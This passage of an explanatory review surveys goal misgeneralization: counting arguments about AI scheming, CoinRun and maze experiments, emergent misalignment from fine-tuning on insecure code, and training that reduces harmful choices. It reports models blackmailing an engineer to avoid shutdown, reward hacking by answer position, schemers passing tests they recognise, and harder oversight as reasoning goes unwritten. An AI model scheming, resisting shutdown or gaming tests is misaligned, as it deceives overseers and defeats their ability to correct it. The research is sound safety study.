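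Friedl and colleagues apply this to honesty. Suppose developers train a model to judge whether code is correct, and a human engineer checks its answers. A model that says whether the code is correct and a model that says what the engineer would conclude earn the same reward as long as the engineer is always right. Their answers differ on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. If the training method doesn't favor one model over another that does equally well in training, it may produce one that predicts the engineer's verdict, even if the engineer made no mistakes during training.

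They reach a firmer conclusion for the case where the engineer makes mistakes in training that follow a pattern the model can learn. Under some technical conditions on the environment, every agent that is optimal for the training reward then predicts the engineer's verdict. The training reward itself favours the wrong answers in this case, so the problem is not ambiguity.

When the engineer makes no mistakes, the theorem proves only that training "may" produce the wrong agent. This would be true whether that happened in half of all training runs or in one in a billion. The theorem also assumes that the method doesn't favour some agents over others when all are optimal in training. The paper's abstract states the result more broadly, for any method that uses feedback and "depends only on agent behaviour". But a method can reward behaviour alone and still be more likely to find some solutions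 than others, as gradient descent was in Peleg and Hein's experiments with small image classifiers.

The theorems about observers also assign no probability to any goal. They show that other goals fit the data as well, and some of the theorems list exactly which ones. But the theorems would all still be true if every training run in the corridor produced an agent that goes for the coin.

Skalse and Abate proved that adding the learner's inductive bias to their definitions would not change which ambiguities count as harmless, because their standard covers every possible true reward function. A learner biased towards coins succeeds if the designer wanted the coin but fails if the designer wanted cell 5. The standard requires success in both cases, so no bias can meet it. But a designer usually has one goal in mind, and for that goal the learner's bias can determine whether training succeeds.

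They also outline a probabilistic alternative to this worst-case analysis, but leave more specific theorems of this kind to future work. Suppose the true reward function is probably simple, and the algorithm picks a simple one whenever one fits the data. Then the learned reward function will probably lead to the right result, as long as all the simple candidates that fit the data lead to the same result. The corridor does not meet this last condition, because "reach the coin" and "reach cell 5" are both simple.

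## If many goals fit the training data, is training likely to find a wrong one?

In the corridor, "reach the coin" and "reach cell 5" fit the training data equally well, and the identifiability theorems don't give the probability that training produces either goal. Some writers on AI risk have tried to estimate it with a counting argument, in which they infer that a kind of outcome is probable because most possible outcomes are of that kind. They have applied the argument mainly to scheming, where a system behaves well in training to pursue a different goal later.

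### Carlsmith's argument for scheming

Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sets out the argument in detail. Suppose developers reward a model for the gold coins it collects in each episode, meaning each separate attempt at a task. The argument then has four steps:

1. A model that does not scheme needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. It has to want gold coins, or something that almost always comes with gold coins, or the reward itself.
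2. A schemer can have almost any goal that reaches beyond the current episode. It might want there to be as many paperclips as possible over all time, or staples, or happiness.
3. In this sense, more of the possible models that earn high reward are schemers than non-schemers.
4. Other things equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer.

The second step assumes that the model understands it is in training and that performing well protects its goal. A model whose goal is to get staples then has a reason to collect coins, because training may change its goal if it performs badly. If both assumptions hold, training data rule out far fewer goals than they did in the corridor, where an agent whose goal was to be in cell 1 would have walked the wrong way and lost the reward.

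Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument. He is not convinced by its last step, which works only if training is about equally likely to produce each of the models counted. Suppose a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well go to a Mexican restaurant anyway. Someone who doesn't know Bob's tastes might do better to give similar odds to each cuisine than to each restaurant.

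Even if schemer-like goals outnumbered the others by 2^100 to one, 100 training steps could overcome that ratio if each step could halve the set of remaining goals. As Carlsmith understands it, a very large model may train for more than a million steps. But he made up the ratio, and the calculation works only if the steps remove schemers faster than other models. If schemers earned exactly the same reward as non-schemers, the reward would not select against them. Carlsmith thinks training may still favour non-schemers, because scheming takes extra reasoning.

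Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone has a strong account of why training would avoid them all. By contrast, he gives little weight to the possibility that a model behaves well in training because it wants the staff who built it to get raises, since that depends on one odd goal.

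Carlsmith describes the hazy counting argument as unprincipled and informal, and suspects that he takes it seriously partly because people around him do. Even so, in *Summing up Scheming AIs (Section 5)*, he attributes a fairly large part of the overall case for expecting schemers to some version of the counting argument. He estimates about a 25% probability of scheming if developers use standard methods to train a somewhat better-than-human model on varied, long, real-world tasks, and the model pursues goals coherently and understands its situation.

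### The same argument applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, construct a parallel argument about overfitting. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can give any output on inputs outside its training data. More of the possible networks therefore overfit, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce one that does. This conclusion is false, so they reject this form of argument.

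Caballero and colleagues trained networks to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using 992 example problems. There are 100,000,000 possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^100,000,000 functions (about 10^430,100,828) assign a sum to every pair. About 10^430,096,561 of these functions get all 992 training problems right. A function drawn at random from that group gets about one new problem in 19,999 right, and its chance of getting more than half of the new problems right is roughly one in 10^185,000,000. Yet the trained networks did generalize to new problems.

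Networks can fit their training data almost perfectly and still do no better than chance on new data. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who found such networks by rewarding bad answers on a separate set of examples. Many of these networks were close, in parameter space, to the one that ordinary training found, which had a test accuracy of 98.5%. Training therefore avoids bad solutions even when they are nearby.

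Belrose and Pope add that the counting argument predicts worse generalization in larger networks, because they can represent more bad functions. They write that wider networks "usually generalize better, and never generalize worse, than narrow networks." This is false as a general claim, since some wider networks generalized worse than narrower ones in the double descent experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues. But Belrose and Pope restrict the claim in a footnote to networks whose starting weights and learning rate are rescaled to suit each width. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test networks scaled that way, so their results don't settle whether the restricted claim is true.

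Double descent is still evidence against the counting argument. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that at the peak in test error, effectively only one model fits the training data. Much larger networks have lower test error, even though many models fit the data and most of the functions that fit are bad. If the number of bad functions determined the outcome, error should be highest where there are the most of them.

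### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability unless we have a reason to favour some. The rule works for dice because people make dice to land on each face equally often. If we instead list all the angles at which a die could come to rest and treat them as equally likely, we would absurdly predict that dice often balance on a corner. If we list only two outcomes, "it happens" and "it does not", every event gets a probability of 50%.

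*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and someone draws a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

| How to draw the chord | When it is longer than a side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
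| Pick two random points on the circle | With one point at a corner of the triangle, the other lies on the third of the circle between the other two corners | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it | The point is in the half of the radius nearer the centre | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint | The point lies in an inner circle with half the radius, and so a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

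Each method treats all its options as equally likely, but the methods give different answers, so the question has no answer until we specify how to draw the chord. The probability of a goal likewise depends on how we count the alternatives. If we treat "reach the coin" and "reach cell 5" as the two equally likely goals in the corridor, "reach the coin" has a probability of 1/2. If we split the second goal into "reach cell 5", "reach the right-hand end" and "go as far right as possible", that probability falls to 1/4, although the training hasn't changed. Carlsmith gets a large number of schemers by counting paperclips, staples and happiness as separate goals.

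Carlsmith objects that Belrose and Pope offer no replacement for the principle of indifference. If we know only that one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer, it seems sensible to give each person a probability of about 1 in 1,000, even though nobody designed the town to make them equally likely to be the murderer. An account of reasoning under ignorance should explain why equal probabilities are sensible there but not for schemers. This is a fair demand, but there is no obvious way to divide up a neural network's possible goals, as there is with the people in the town.

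### Hubinger's reply: count programs, not functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has used counting arguments himself, replied in a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He considers data points that lie on a straight line. Many different programs compute that line, because one can add comments or other useless code to the shortest one. If these programs are overlooked, there may seem to be only one way to learn the line and a huge number of ways to memorize the points, since a memorizer can do anything away from the points.

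Suppose every program is 1,000 bits long, the line takes 100 bits to specify, and a table of the memorized points takes 600. The line leaves 900 bits free, so 2^900 programs compute it. The table leaves 400 bits free, so at most 2^400 programs use it, whatever they do on other inputs. Programs that compute the line outnumber those that use the table by at least 2^500 to one. Counted this way, most programs that fit the data generalize, for the same reason that a small network takes up a large region of a big network's parameter space.

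Hubinger therefore accepts that counting functions is unsound but denies that he ever relied on it. He argues that a mathematical model of deep learning must first of all predict generalization. On his view, a model that predicts overfitting is a bad model, and its failure is not evidence about counts made with a better one.

The reply supports counting as a method, but it doesn't settle whether schemers are more numerous. A later comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* defends the argument on the grounds that "the goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness". A program can leave its goal unspecified and pursue whatever the next bits happen to encode. Suppose the intended goal takes 50 bits to specify, while a schemer needs 30 bits of extra machinery and can then have any goal. One in 2^50 settings of the bits gives the intended goal and one in 2^30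 gives a schemer, so schemers are about a million times more common. If the machinery takes 70 bits, they are about a million times rarer. The comment argues that a very capable model would already have the planning skills that scheming requires, so scheming would take few extra bits. It also concedes that deception takes more computation than honesty, which a count of program lengths leaves out.

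Nobody has measured these numbers for a neural network. Belrose and Pope's side objected that training adjusts the parameters of a network of fixed size and does not search through programs of different lengths. Hubinger answered that one can count only programs of a fixed size. He would also be happy to count parameter settings instead, but he thinks researchers don't yet understand parameter space well enough to do that effectively. His critics replied, correctly, that whether more settings give schemers than non-schemers is then an open empirical question. Even a correct count would be incomplete, since gradient descent does better than random sampling from networks that fit the training data, at least in small image classifiers.

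### An early lesson from double descent

Hubinger had tried to draw conclusions about goals from generalization research in December 2019, soon after Nakkiran and colleagues published their results. In *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* and its sequel, *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), he argued that among networks with zero training error, larger ones generalize better because they are simpler in some sense that ignores noise in the weights. He thought that all improvement past the interpolation threshold comes from inductive bias, whereas some people expected inductive bias to matter less as models and datasets grew.

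He then applied this to mesa-optimizers, which are learned models that search for whatever scores well on some internal objective. Because a search procedure is a compact way to produce a lot of useful behaviour, he expected a bias towards simplicity to favour mesa-optimizers. He also expected it to favour objectives that resemble the intended one but are simpler.

Qiu and colleagues later found that larger language models had shorter descriptions than smaller ones with the same loss, which supports part of this argument. The step from short descriptions to internal search is much weaker. A comment on *Inductive biases stick around* points out that "simple" can mean either smooth or short to describe. A tall square wave has a short description but is not smooth, and a penalty on large weights makes a function smoother without shortening its description. If training favours smooth functions,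 it need not favour search, and even if it favours short descriptions, the short functions it finds may not search. Carlsmith also complains that people discussing simplicity and scheming are often vague about which kind of simplicity they mean.

### Carlsmith's reply: what property does training favour?

Carlsmith grants that the hazy argument would have led people to give substantial weight to overfitting, and he thinks this would have been reasonable before anyone had seen the evidence. But he doesn't think the evidence should now make us confident that models won't scheme.

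He extends the example of Bob. Suppose Bob's town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and we know only that he ate out on Saturday. A Chinese restaurant seems a good guess. Now suppose the town also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and we learn that Bob played golf last week. If we had guessed his activity by counting venues, we would have wrongly guessed the cinema. But knowing that he likes golf tells us little about what he eats, so a Chinese restaurant still seems a good guess.

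It would be different if we had seen Bob seek out Mexican restaurants in another city where Chinese ones were more common. Similarly, Carlsmith argues that the success of deep learning is evidence against scheming only if we can name a property that training favours and show that schemers lack it. One candidate is behaving similarly on training data and new data, but a schemer pursues the same goal on both. Another is simplicity, but schemers might have simpler goals than other models. Carlsmith finds arguments from simplicity weak and gives more weight to the extra reasoning that schemers have to do.

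The analogy makes counting look slightly more reliable than it is. Networks have generalized on a great many tasks, even though for each task, far more of the functions that fit the training data generalize badly than well. If Bob had chosen the rarer option on hundreds of outings of every kind, we would stop using the number of venues to predict where he goes, but we still wouldn't know that he dislikes Chinese food. Similarly, the record of deep learning removes most of the support that a raw count gives to scheming, but it isn't evidence against scheming.

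Belrose and Pope need such evidence, because they put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. They argue briefly that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that it could escape. They also describe deep networks as collections of shallower ones, in which long chains of reasoning would be hard to implement. Each argument is based on a property of networks, as Carlsmith asked, but they give no measurement that would justify a figure as low as 0.1%. Current models carry out long chains of reasoning by writing out intermediate steps, so a limit on reasoning within the network would not rule out scheming.

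*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* also claims that deep learning must be strongly biased towards generalizing as people want, since otherwise it would not be economically useful. A comment on the essay explains this usefulness differently: when a model generalizes badly, developers look for the gap in the training data, fill it and try again. This works for overfitting because held-out examples expose it. A schemer would do well on any test that it recognized as a test, so developers would see no failure to correct.

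### Does a network have a goal apart from its behaviour?

Belrose and Pope consider one way to keep the principle of indifference for goals while rejecting it for functions. The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the principle only to whatever is most fundamental in explaining an outcome, so it might apply to goals if a network had a separate "goal slot" that drove its behaviour. Belrose and Pope think it more likely that networks learn many habits suited to different contexts, and that a goal is just a convenient description of the behaviour. Even an explicit internal objective might not describe what a system does. In their example, a hospital's planning system asks a language model for many surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Under strong optimization, it would find plans that fool the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the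 operating room, rather than plot against lawyers. Carlsmith replies that explicit goals do explain some human behaviour. For example, he buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there and has worked out that a flight will get him there. He agrees that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models' goals were only descriptions of their behaviour. But if a model plans as people do, calling its goal a summary of its behaviour does not make its behaviour in new situations any safer.

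### What can a count of goals support?

Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counting arguments to the creationist claim that evolution could not have produced working proteins because almost all possible sequences of amino acids are useless. Selection favors sequences that work, so their rarity is a poor guide to whether evolution will find them. In the comments on *Counting arguments in AI safety*, one reader held that friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of goals. The author replied that only a vanishing fraction of the possible sets of DNA that would produce something as intelligent as a mouse would also produce legs, yet evolution produces legs readily.

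Legs evolved because they affected survival. Selection can find a rare good option among many bad ones only if it responds to the difference between them, and the reward in the corridor doesn't. So the comparison with evolution answers the claim that good behaviour in training is too rare to find, but not the worry about goals that produce the same behaviour in training.

To argue that training will probably find a wrong goal, or the right one, we therefore have to weight each goal by how likely training is to produce it. Once we know those weights, the number of goals adds no information. Most goals that fit the data are wrong, but training could still be likely to find the right one. It could also find a wrong one even though networks generalize to new examples of the kind they trained on.

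The hazy argument still has some force because many different goals could lead a model to scheme. Evidence that a model doesn't care about paperclips barely lowers the probability that it schemes for some other reason, but evidence that it has the intended goal would lower it a lot. This is a good reason to investigate scheming, but it doesn't establish how likely scheming is. Carlsmith's estimate of 25% and Belrose and Pope's estimate of 0.1% both depend on judgments about what training favours, which experiments can test by training networks on data that fit more than one goal.

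## What do trained networks do when training leaves the goal open?

Researchers can find out which goal training favours by training an agent in an environment where two goals earn the same reward, then testing it where the goals require different actions. Langosco and colleagues published the first such experiments with deep reinforcement learning in 2021. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game that resembles the corridor with the coin.

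### A coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then tested the agents with the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

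The result was the same with several random seeds, which set a run's starting weights and sequence of levels. If training were equally likely to produce "get the coin" and "go right", about half of the agents should have gone for the coin.

When the researchers put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, agents missed it far less often, and they missed it even less when more levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last 20% of each training level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere.

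In a second game, it was harder to stop agents from learning a proxy. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and the agents learned to go to the corner. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, so going to the corner didn't always work. These agents still used the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large. An agent can therefore pursue a proxy even when the proxy sometimes fails during training.

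In a third game, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents made detours to collect keys they didn't need. Some spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in their inventory display. Langosco and colleagues suggest that networks tend to learn proxies that use simpler features than the intended goal or give more frequent feedback. Agents picked up keys more often than they opened chests.

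### Colour or shape?

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and found a stranger explanation in how digital images represent colour. Images have separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow combines red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel alone.

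Most of their first 100 agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line. A green line looks just like the yellow line from training in the green channel, so an agent that relies on this channel has reason to choose it, while one that relies on the red channel will tend to choose the gem. In another test, on a plain black background, agents split about evenly between a red line and a green one, although their training had differed only in the random seed.

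The channel explained only part of the agents' preferences. An agent's choice between the red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well. In another experiment, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one both strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and still navigated well. A developer who tested only a few training runs would probably have missed that behaviour.

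Similar variation occurs outside games. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They varied details such as the random seed while training models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records. Models that scored equally on ordinary test data behaved differently on tests designed to probe how they made predictions.

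They distinguish this from cases in which the training data favour the wrong feature. For example, one skin cancer classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so any accurate model trained on those images would tend to use them. But if models from the same training process have different faults, the data probably left the choice of feature open and an arbitrary detail of training settled it, as with the red and green lines. In CoinRun, the data also left the choice open, but the networks' inductive bias settled it the same way nearly every time.

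### Predicting which goal an agent learns

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict such choices from an agent's training history. They trained 108 agents to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. Twelve agents had one goal object throughout, and 96 trained on one object and then on another. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen.

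These agents chose between objects in a largely consistent way, even though training had never required them to choose between two. When the researchers gave each object a single score for each agent, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would more often reach first in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate them. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what the yellow gem had seemed to show.

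Brown and Young explain the preferences with a small mathematical model. Each colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until the total reaches a target, and features that the network learns more easily get a larger share of the increase. Suppose the target is 10 and shape gets four fifths of any increase. The values after training are then:

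| Feature | Red cross only | Red cross, then black cross | Black cross only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 8 | 9.6 | 8 |
| Red | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 0.4 | 2 |

After training on the red cross, the agent already values a black cross at 8, so the second stage adds only 2 and the agent learns little about black. Given a red ring and a black ring, it would still prefer the red one, although its most recent goal was black. The real agents behaved similarly. Values from the first stage persisted, and a feature shared by both goals grew stronger and kept the agents from learning the new feature.

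The full model also allows for confusion between features. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explains little of the differences. Brown and Young used one kind of network and one random seed per agent, so their results leave out the variation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found.

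Training can also widen a small initial lead that one goal has over others that earn the same reward. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analyse an idealized agent that has several fixed policies and learns only how often to use each. They prove that training suppresses policies that earn less than the highest reward. Among policies tied for the highest reward, training widens the lead of any that starts out more common.

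Suppose an agent in CoinRun starts by heading for the coin in 20% of games, heading for the right-hand end in 40%, and failing in the other 40%. By the time the failures have fallen to 1%, the equations give about 11% for the coin and 88% for the right-hand end. The ratio between the two policies has grown from two to one to eight to one, although both always earned the same reward. This happens because the policy the agent uses more often gets larger updates while the failures are disappearing. The calculation leaves out changes to the policies themselves, which also occur in real networks.

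### Why does narrow training change language models so broadly?

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language-model counterpart of CoinRun. The model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every label was accurate, but the model learned to choose by position, and its behaviour also shifted on kinds of data it had never trained on.

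Fine-tuning raises a similar ambiguity, because examples from one narrow task can fit either a narrow or a broad change in behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. The model could have fitted these examples by changing only how it wrote code, but it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers call emergent misalignment.

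*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original figures. After training on 6,000 code examples, the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course. The model therefore seems to have learned from the apparent intent behind the code, though most of its answers were still harmless.

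In 2026, Soligo and colleagues compared a narrow solution, which behaves badly only in the training domain, with the general one. According to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), they found that the general solution was much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, the paper by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, also reports a search for a narrower solution, in which one model was fine-tuned on risky financial advice with 29 different schedules for varying the learning rate. None gave clearly better behaviour on other topics at a similar or lower training loss. This is weak evidence that a narrow solution is hard to find, since all 29 runs may have ended at much the same solution.

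One explanation is that the model already represents different kinds of speaker, and the easiest way to fit bad advice is to act more like a reckless one. Nadaf tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model. He gave the model identical answers after a description of the speaker as either dangerously reckless or carefully cautious, and recorded how its activations (the numbers it computes internally) differed. The differences for four unrelated topics lay in much the same few directions.

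Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the result was not a model that gave bad advice on only one topic. Fine-tuning this model on insecure code also produced no more misaligned answers than fine-tuning it on the version for a security course. The experiment is better evidence for a shared representation than for any account of how the model infers intent.

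Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far such behaviour spreads. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice on medicine or extreme sports and tested them on other topics. After a standard statistical transformation of the rates, the results for each pair of topics fell close to a single line across models and training settings. Weight decay barely changed the slope of the line, and reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less of the trained behaviour. Updating only the last three layers changed the slope. From medical to do-it-yourself advice, it was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when only the first three layers were updated. Excessive flattery spread about equally whether the first three or last three layers were updated.

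Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied why some fine-tuned behaviours stay narrow, appearing mainly under the prompt used in training. They fine-tuned 120 models to show behaviours such as flattery or mentioning goblins, each under one of 15 system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message). They measured narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus the average rate under other prompts. Behaviours spread more when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its default one. The correlation between distance from the default and narrowness was 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other.

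They also tested this by first training a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it would by default, and then training it to flatter under that prompt. Narrowness fell from 26 to 5.6 percentage points for flattery but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins, so closeness to the default is at best part of the explanation.

Researchers still disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is, though its existence is better established than its size or cause. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples had at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that measured rates change substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, and it describes the cause of the broad misalignment as contested.

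### Does good behaviour spread too?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in 2025 that models from across the industry sometimes did harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to do this. The most obvious was to generate similar dilemmas and train the model on responses that refused the harmful option. The alternative was to train it on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice.

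| Additional training | Amount of text | Harmful behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, plain refusals | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, refusals with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best in those audits, although its training data was much less like the test and contained about 1/28 as much text as the largest set of dilemmas. Similarly, the production model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike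 its training.

Plain refusals are consistent with both "avoid harm" and "avoid harm in scenes like this one". Kutasov and colleagues think that explaining the reasons for an action teaches the principle as well as the action. As one step in preparing the advice data, a model rewrote each response to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate of harmful behaviour was 19%. The quality of the responses clearly mattered, but this comparison does not show that the trained model learned the principle. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand why their methods work.

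They attribute much of the original problem to safety training that consisted mostly of ordinary conversations. In an unfamiliar scene, the model therefore did what its earlier training text, including science fiction, suggested an AI would do. Harmful behaviour was more common when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

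Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a less hopeful assessment of alignment training at Anthropic. Lindsey writes that this training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update summarizes a developer's experience and gives no failure rate, but it comes from a team that investigates such failures in current models.

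These experiments cannot show whether bad behaviour spreads more easily than good behaviour, because they used different models, amounts of data and tests. People also judge the two by different standards. A rate of 6% misaligned answers counts as alarming spread, but a safety measure that worked in only 6% of new situations would count as a failure. How far a behaviour spreads depends on more than whether it is good or bad. Harmless habits such as mentioning goblins spread widely under some prompts and hardly at all under others, and a small amount of ethical advice carried over to quite different situations.

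### What can behaviour reveal about a goal?

Networks learn some of the goals that fit their training more often than others, so the counting argument would have predicted these results poorly. But the goal they learn most often is not reliably the intended one. The experiments do not show how often training goes wrong in practice, since researchers designed many of them to produce a failure.

Tests can rule out some descriptions of a goal. "Go right" and "go to the wall" both fitted the CoinRun agent's behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, which ruled out "go to the wall". With the yellow gem, "prefers yellow" fitted the first test, and the role of the colour channels became clear only in a test with a green line.

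The CoinRun agent also had a critic, which estimates future reward and guides training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic and the part that chose actions had therefore learned different proxies for the coin. It may be a mistake to look for a single goal in such an agent, even if "go right" predicts its movements well.

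Good behaviour in tests is harder to interpret if a model can recognize the tests. Barzdukas and colleagues built a small language model that answered as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labeled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 40% to zero.

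In another version, each question included a year. After training on questions from 2025, the model still performed poorly on those from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 questions did not fix its performance on 2027 questions. The researchers had built these policies into the model, so the results show only that such failures are possible. But a developer who tested the model only on the kind of question it had trained on would have seen steady improvement.

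Anthropic noted a related limit in its August 2026 report on AI agents that develop fixes for alignment failures. Its audits are only proxies for misalignment in real use, and it had not tested whether the improvements would persist through extensive further training on other tasks.

Researchers can also read a model's written reasoning, which may include its reasons for an action. Lindsey warns that this evidence may be getting weaker, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so his team is working on ways to monitor models' internal activations directly. Nadaf's experiment is a small example of what such access allows, which is changing a suspected cause of the behaviour and observing the effect.

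## Do theories of goals repeat the faults of the old theory?

Training favours some goals over others that earn the same reward, so a useful theory of goals should help predict which ones. Similarly, classical generalization theory needed to help predict which functions training would favour among those that fit the same data. The reasons it failed are now fairly clear, so we can check theories of goals for the same faults.

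### Four tests

The four tests below are original to this report. The first three are based on ways the classical bounds and their successors failed, and the fourth is based on what exposed those failures.

1. Does the theory respond to structure in the data? Capacity bounds had the same value for real and random labels, although only the real labels led to good predictions.
2. Does it describe what training finds, and not everything the network could express? The VC dimension covers every function in the hypothesis class, including those that gradient descent never reaches.
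3. Do its predictions move the right way with more data or larger models? Some norm-based bounds grew with the training set while test error fell, and parameter counts tended to rank larger networks as worse when they were better.
4. Can we check its predictions by measurement? Classical theory passed this test, which is how researchers found out that it failed the others.

Earlier authors drew up similar lists for generalization bounds. Nagarajan and Kolter called it a fundamental requirement that a bound shrink as the training set grows, even if its value is large. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) lists this requirement among several others and finds that no known bound meets them all. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, set out seven requirements. A theory's predictions should change correctly with the difficulty of the data, the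 size of the training set, the architecture and the optimizer. They should also be close to the true error, practical to compute and backed by a proof. Valle-Pérez and Louis tested their own PAC-Bayes bound on 19 architectures and five image datasets. The bound was non-vacuous and tracked changes in data difficulty, training set size and architecture, but it could not reflect the choice of optimizer.

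Proof is not one of the four tests because it does not separate good theories from bad ones here. The capacity bounds were all correct theorems, but they failed to explain deep networks.

The identifiability theorems pass the first test, because what they leave undetermined depends on the kind of data. They fail the second, because they list every goal that fits the data without assigning a probability to any of them. Their record on the third is mixed. More varied environments shorten the list, and more episodes of the same kind correctly leave it unchanged, but the theorems predict nothing about larger models. They also do poorly on the fourth, because one can calculate the list for a small environment but no observation of a trained agent could disprove it.

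### Training against an adversary

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study what happens when the situations that separate two goals are rare but present in training. They call a situation distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal scores more than a fixed amount C below the best possible score on the intended goal. In a proxy-distinguishing shift, the share of distinguishing situations rises from a small α in training to a larger β in deployment.

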